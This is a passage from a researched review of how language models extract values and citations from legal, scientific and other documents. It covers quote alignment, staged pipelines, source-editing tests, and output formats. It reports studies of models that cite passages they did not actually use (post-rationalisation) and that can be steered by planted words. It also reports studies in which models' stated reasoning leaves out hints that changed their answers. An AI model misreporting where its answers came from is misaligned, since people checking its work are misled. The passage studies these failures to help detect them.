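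### Real citations under the wrong issue

The experts considered only 72 to 74 per cent of the remaining citations relevant to the issue under which the model had listed them. Most of the others were in the judgment but had not helped to decide that issue. The experts' own lists agreed with an F1 of 97 per cent, so the question was not especially vague. About one in five of the model's explanations of why the judge had cited an authority were also wrong.

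A parser such as Linkoln only recognises citations that are in the text, so its output can't include invented ones. Piccioli and colleagues compared Linkoln's output with the model's on 31 judgments. The first expert checked 19 of these and the second checked 20, with some checked by both. The comparison excluded principles and other references that the parser can't handle.

| Source of the citations | Precision, first expert | Recall, first expert | Precision, second expert | Recall, second expert |
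|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, whole judgment | 57.8% | 96.1% | 39.5% | 88.2% |
| Parser, judge's reasons only | 81.3% | 96.1% | 53.6% | 88.2% |
| Model, after the filter | 88.1% | 76.6% | 74.6% | 77.9% |

The parser found more of the relevant citations, and the model was better at leaving out irrelevant ones. But the parser can't match citations to issues. In a combined design, which Piccioli and colleagues did not test, the parser could number the citations in the judgment and the model could return the numbers of those that belong to each issue. The model could then choose a wrong citation but not invent one.

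### Replacing the model's words with the court's

In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) extracted a single long field, the court's description of what the offender did, from Slovak criminal verdicts. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a definition, several examples, and the phrases that usually come before and after the description. The prompt allowed the model to return "null" with a reason.

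Software then aligned each output with the verdict. It found the passage that the output appeared to copy and replaced the output with the passage's exact text. If no passage was similar enough, the alignment failed.

Bendová and colleagues don't say how similar the texts had to be, but *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) gives the limits for a comparable method. The method counts how many tokens (words or parts of words) it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into a passage from the source. It uses the closest passage if that number is no more than ten and no more than 15 per cent of the output's length. Otherwise, it discards the output. The Slovak descriptions averaged about 314 tokens, so the ten-token limit would allow changes to only about 3 per cent of a typical one.

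Bendová and colleagues write that alignment "effectively eliminated hallucinations", which is a fair claim about the wording. Before alignment, only 26 of 100 outputs matched the verdict exactly, though 97 were at least 95 per cent similar. A verbatim check would have rejected the other 74, most of them nearly identical to it. But small differences can matter. A description averages 1,257 characters, so even a 1 per cent difference is about 12 characters, enough to change a date or a sum of money.

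Repairing a quote is also safer in the Slovak records because the passage is itself the value, so restoring the court's words corrects the value too. In a record that stores a separate value beside each quote, repair can restore the quote but leave a wrong value next to it.

But an aligned passage may still be incomplete or include the wrong text. On 400 ordinary verdicts, the model returned a description for 395, of which 367 matched the human version and 28 differed from it by more than 5 per cent. Bendová and colleagues found that these differences usually arose because the model continued past the end of the description or stopped too soon.

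An extract that stops too soon can change the meaning of the text. One example in the prompt describes a man who drove through the town of Liptovský Mikuláš despite a 36-month driving ban. If a model stopped before the ban, the extract would consist entirely of the court's words but describe an ordinary drive.

Alignment can't help when the model returns nothing. Extraction failed in 24 of 200 verdicts chosen for their difficulty. In nearly all of the 24, the description had an unusual form, and the model reported that there was none, as the prompt instructed. The prompt overconfidently states that a description ends with "teda" (thus) or a similar word "in 100% of cases", and that a text which doesn't meet the stated conditions has no description.

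Text patterns did almost as well on the ordinary verdicts, matching the human version to within 5 per cent in 358 of the 400. Software collected the phrases for these patterns from the verdicts, and the researchers marked which ones open or close a description. A simpler set of patterns that they listed by hand matched in only 138. The collected patterns found a description in 96.8 per cent of all 112,864 verdicts. A pipeline that uses the model only where the patterns find nothing matched the human version in 368 of the 400, and would send the model fewer than 4,000 verdicts from the full collection.

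### When the first step is wrong

The Slovak prompt has the model decide whether a description exists before copying it. Other systems make this decision in a separate call. In *Classify First, and Then Extract*, Kwak, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had a model identify which kinds of information a legal text contained. The program used the answer to choose the prompt and worked examples for a second call, which extracted only those kinds. In tests on two language models, this gave better results overall than a single prompt with examples of every kind.

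The examples in the second call were also more relevant, so the gain may not come from splitting the task. A fairer baseline would be a single call with equally relevant examples.

*ConstructCIE* came closer to isolating the effect of splitting the task. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 models on reports of building-site accidents. In one arrangement, the model extracted all the causes of an accident together. In the other, it took one category at a time, first deciding whether the report mentioned it and then extracting the details. Both used worked examples chosen by type of accident. Extracting everything together generally gave better exact and near-exact matches with the human annotations. Taking the categories separately sometimes did better on a looser score, which required only that the extracted text contain certain keywords, so an overlong extract could pass.

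Whether it helps to check first that the information is present depends partly on how often it is. Among the 530 accident reports, about 34 mention a managerial cause. If an extractor invented a managerial cause for 10 per cent of the other 496, it would produce about 50 false values. A presence check that is right 90 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the extractor's, would cut these to about five and lose about three real values. Every report describes the working circumstances, so for that category the same check would lose 53 real values and prevent no false ones. ChatExtract's first prompt suits its task because few sentences contain the wanted data.

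The 2025 survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* describes first-step errors in a strict pipeline as irreversible. These errors inevitably cause failures in the next step because it relies entirely on the first step's output. The survey adds that details found later could have helped correct the first decision, but a strict pipeline cannot pass them back.

The harm from an error in the first step depends on the kind of error and on what the prompt allows the second step to do. If the first step misses a category, the second never looks for it. If the first step reports a category that is absent, the second can still return nothing, provided the prompt allows it. In *ConstructCIE*, a wrong accident type does less harm because it affects only the choice of examples, and the model still reads the whole report and looks for every cause.

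In the second step of Piccioli and colleagues' two-step route, the model receives one issue per call, with an instruction to extract the reasoning for it. It has no instruction to reject a false issue or add a missing one. If the issue is false, the model can attach real citations to it, and these will pass the filter. The published citation scores don't show this effect, because the experts dropped the four false issues before scoring the other fields.

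The scores also leave out citations that belong to issues the model missed. The model found 75.5 per cent of the issues that at least one expert listed, and 75 per cent of the relevant citations within the issues it found. If the missed issues had about as many citations each as the others, the records contain about 57 per cent (0.755 × 0.75) of the citations they should.

The parser could help find some of the missing issues. If it recognises a case in the judge's reasons that appears in none of the records, the judge may have used that case to decide an issue the model overlooked. Some of these citations would be routine references, but a program could mark them all and send the judgment back to the model, giving it a more specific task than searching the whole text again.

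## Experiments on whether the quote produced the answer

In post-rationalisation, a model chooses a value first and then finds a passage that fits. A reader can still check the value against the quote, but a good quote doesn't prove that the model got the value from the source text.

### Planted words

Wallat and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer questions with citations. After the model had answered questions from Wikipedia passages, the researchers took a few words it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to a passage that gave no evidence for the answer, and ran the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57 per cent if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for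 something else.

These figures measure how often planted words attract a citation, so they don't mean that 57 per cent of ordinary citations are post-rationalised. Command R+ may also be especially prone to post-rationalisation, because it writes a full answer without citations before writing the cited version.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5 (7B). They took four words from a cited sentence and added them to a passage the model could have cited but hadn't. The citation moved to that passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13 per cent) on three sets of Wikipedia questions, but for only 25 of 864 (3 per cent) on questions about web text. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 57 per cent is higher partly because they counted only cases where the model repeated the statement. Counting every case would lower their figure to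 between 36 and 40 per cent, closing somewhat less than half of the gap with the Wikipedia questions.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why the test needs a comparison run without planted words. When they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Without the planted words, the figure was 100 per cent, because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. Without this comparison, the first result would look like strong evidence of post-rationalisation.

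In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Matching words can therefore determine a citation, but this doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read it in the article, which was still available, and attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan add that citing the summary could count as following instructions, since it now contains the words.

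Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing depends on word matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 (8B) each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which signals made the model start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The signals at the answer were not among the most decisive, which suggests that the model can decide to cite in parallel with producing the answer. The experiment covered only short, single-fact answers.

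All three studies tested numbered citations. Post-rationalisation may be more or less common with quotes, because a model has to reproduce a passage's words to quote it but can cite it by adding only "[4]".

### Changed numbers

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the answer instead of the citation. They found a number, often a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false number and had relied on memory if it repeated the original. They discarded cases where it gave neither.

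The share of answers that kept the old number rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3 per cent for the largest tested (14B), and was 15.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 (8B). Among the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of these answers still included a citation. The share that kept the old number also depended on how far the researchers moved the date.

| Change in the year | Qwen2.5 (7B) kept the old number | Qwen2.5 (14B) kept the old number |
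|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date 150 years off may be right to do so, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. Qwen2.5 (7B) kept the old number more often when it could also produce that number without any passages (13.2 per cent of cases) than when it could not (2.9 per cent). An extractor is therefore probably more likely to ignore the supplied text when a trial is famous than when it is obscure. Even when the model could produce the number without the passages, it followed the altered passages in 191 of 220 cases.

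Abbas and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to judge if a passage supports an answer could identify the answers that came from memory. It did no better than chance, even when it read only the cited passage. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees. That can't be the reason here, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered number. None of the passages cited for the 35 answers from memory contained that number, so searching each cited passage for the number in the answer would have flagged all 35. The search would also have flagged about 13 of the 373 cited answers that did follow the passages. In an unaltered document, the remembered number usually matches the text, and then comparing the two can't show whether the model read the number or remembered it.

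In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model reported the changed number but added a warning that the source looked wrong. A record with fields only for a value and a quote has no place for such a warning.

Removing a passage is less informative than changing it. If another passage repeats the number, or the model remembers it, the answer can stay the same even though the model had used the removed passage. Abbas and colleagues measured how much removing a passage lowered the probability of an answer, but this measure distinguished remembered answers from those read in the text only slightly better than chance.

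Models seem to follow altered sources more reliably when they can copy a value than when they have to work it out. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) changed facts in a football database and asked the same questions about the original and altered tables. GPT-5.4-Mini answered every question correctly with both versions when the answer was in one row. On questions that required combining tables and ordering events by date, its accuracy fell from 77.0 per cent with the original tables to 58.1 per cent with the altered ones. Wang and Liu did not count how many of the wrong answers matched the original facts, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

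When a document is private, the model has no memorized answer that could compete with the text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 gave the altered reading of invoices and other office files in every trial.

### Stated reasoning

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show where a value came from. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether it mentions what influenced the answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, when the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young ran a similar test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning mentioned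 the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did.

A model's reasoning can omit a hint without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any short explanation leaves things out, so these tests may be measuring incompleteness. METR, which evaluates AI models, argues similarly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that the reasoning should be treated as a scratchpad, which can be useful without recording every influence.

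A reader can check a quotation against the document, but not the model's account of how it reached its answer. Given the low rates for hints, neither a quote nor the reasoning around it should be treated as a record of what the model did. Those rates are no reason to distrust quotes as evidence of what the document contains.

### Quote first or value first

Most language models write from left to right, and each word depends on the prompt and the words already written. Let *d* be the document, *q* the quote and *v* the value. If the quote comes first, the model generates *q* with probability P(*q* | *d*) and then *v* with probability P(*v* | *d*, *q*), so the quote can directly influence the value. If the value comes first, the model generates *v* with probability P(*v* | *d*) and then *q* with probability P(*q* | *d*, *v*), so the value can influence the quote but the quote can't change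 the value.

An instruction to quote is part of the prompt, so it can affect the value even when the quote comes last. A model may also select a quote because it fits a value the model was already likely to give.

No published experiment seems to have swapped the quote and value fields in an extraction record. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on whether a model gives its reasoning before or after its answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 join the last letters of several words and return JSON with a reason and an answer. With a setting that guarantees valid JSON, the model put the answer before the reason in every response, and it scored far worse than when the prompt only asked for JSON. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) also found that putting the conclusion first removed the benefit of a structured reasoning prompt.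 Both results concern problems that need several steps of reasoning, so the order may matter less for copying a dose from a sentence.

Hidden reasoning weakens the contrast further. A model that reasons before its visible output may choose a value during that reasoning, then write the quote field before the value field. The record then looks as if the quote led to the value, although the model chose the value first.

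In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) measured how strongly an earlier conclusion can outweigh the text. They changed a fact in a passage and had a model reason from the altered version. They then restored the original passage and had the model answer with its old reasoning still in place. On one set of questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the restored passage in 24 per cent of cases. When they sent the same reasoning and passage in a separate call, with the passage last, the rate rose to 78 per cent. Across three models and two sets of questions, a separate call raised the rate by 30 to 61 percentage points.

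Putting the passage last accounted for most of the gain in two of the three models. Having the model reason again resolved most of the conflicts, but telling it to verify its old reasoning didn't. In staged extraction, it may therefore help to put the source passage after the draft value in the checking prompt and have the model extract the value again. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since an extractor's source normally stays the same between calls.

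### Whether strict formats lower accuracy

Tam and colleagues argued more broadly that strict formats impair reasoning. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 76.0 per cent in free text, 74.7 per cent when the prompt requested JSON without a schema, and 49.3 per cent with a schema. On classification tasks, strict formats were often harmless and sometimes helped, perhaps because they limited the possible answers. Formatting errors may have caused some of the losses. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5 to 23.4 per cent on the mathematics problems with a JSON schema, but about 60 per cent of its JSON answers had such errors.

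Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Later experiments suggest that the loss depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested hard mathematics problems with a long JSON schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent with or without the schema, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent. When Fan used a prose prompt to request the same steps, Haiku's score fell only to 80.7 per cent, so the length of the instructions explains little of the loss. Much of the loss occurred because the JSON answers hit the length limit, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish.

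Haiku recovered about 80 per cent of the loss when it reasoned freely first and then converted its answer to JSON. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports similar recoveries. It attributes most of the loss to asking for a format in the prompt, and very little to the software that enforces the format.

Extraction may not follow the same pattern. In the heart reports that Morgado and colleagues studied, enforcing the format roughly tripled the number of fields that GPT-OSS wrongly filled. A designer who needs strict output can test extracting in free text first and converting the result to JSON in a separate step.

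### A test for extraction

Anyone with a set of documents can test whether extracted values depend on them by editing the documents and rerunning the extraction. For example, if a report states that a trial randomised 180 patients, the tester can change the number to 190 throughout the report, then compare the new value and quote with the old ones.

| New value | Number in the new quote | Likely explanation |
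|---|---|---|
| 190 | 190 | The value followed the document |
| 180 | 190 | The value came from memory, and the model added a quote that doesn't support it |
| 180 | 180 | The model recalled or invented the quote, or an old copy of the number remains |
| 190 | 180 | The model miscopied the quote or recalled it from training |
| Empty | None | The model abstained, perhaps because the change conflicts with other figures |

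The edit has to change every copy of the number, including those in tables and the abstract. Abbas and colleagues at first left passage titles unchanged, so a model could still read the old year in "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5 (7B) from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that also rewrites passages from which a reader could work out the old value. In the trial report, that means changing the group sizes and any percentages based on them.

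The new number should be plausible, and the tester should also rerun the unaltered report, because some values change between identical runs. The tester should report results for well-known and obscure documents separately. To make that comparison fair, *MemoReason* (2026) builds real and fictitious documents from the same template, so that only the model's familiarity with them differs.

If none of *n* independent edits leaves the old value in place, the true rate at which edits do so is probably below about 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval. With 100 such edits, the rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per cent.

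A value that changes with the document can still be wrong. If someone changed the satellite's response limit from 65 g to 70 g, Qwen-plus would probably report 70 g as the abort limit and quote the altered sentence. The answer would depend on the document but would still be wrong, because the response limit is not the abort limit.

The full edit also doesn't show which sentence the model used. To test that, the tester can change the number only in the quoted sentence. If the extracted value changes too, that sentence affected it; if not, the model may have used another copy of the number. Running the same edits with the quote field before and after the value, and with hidden reasoning on and off, would also measure how much the field order matters.
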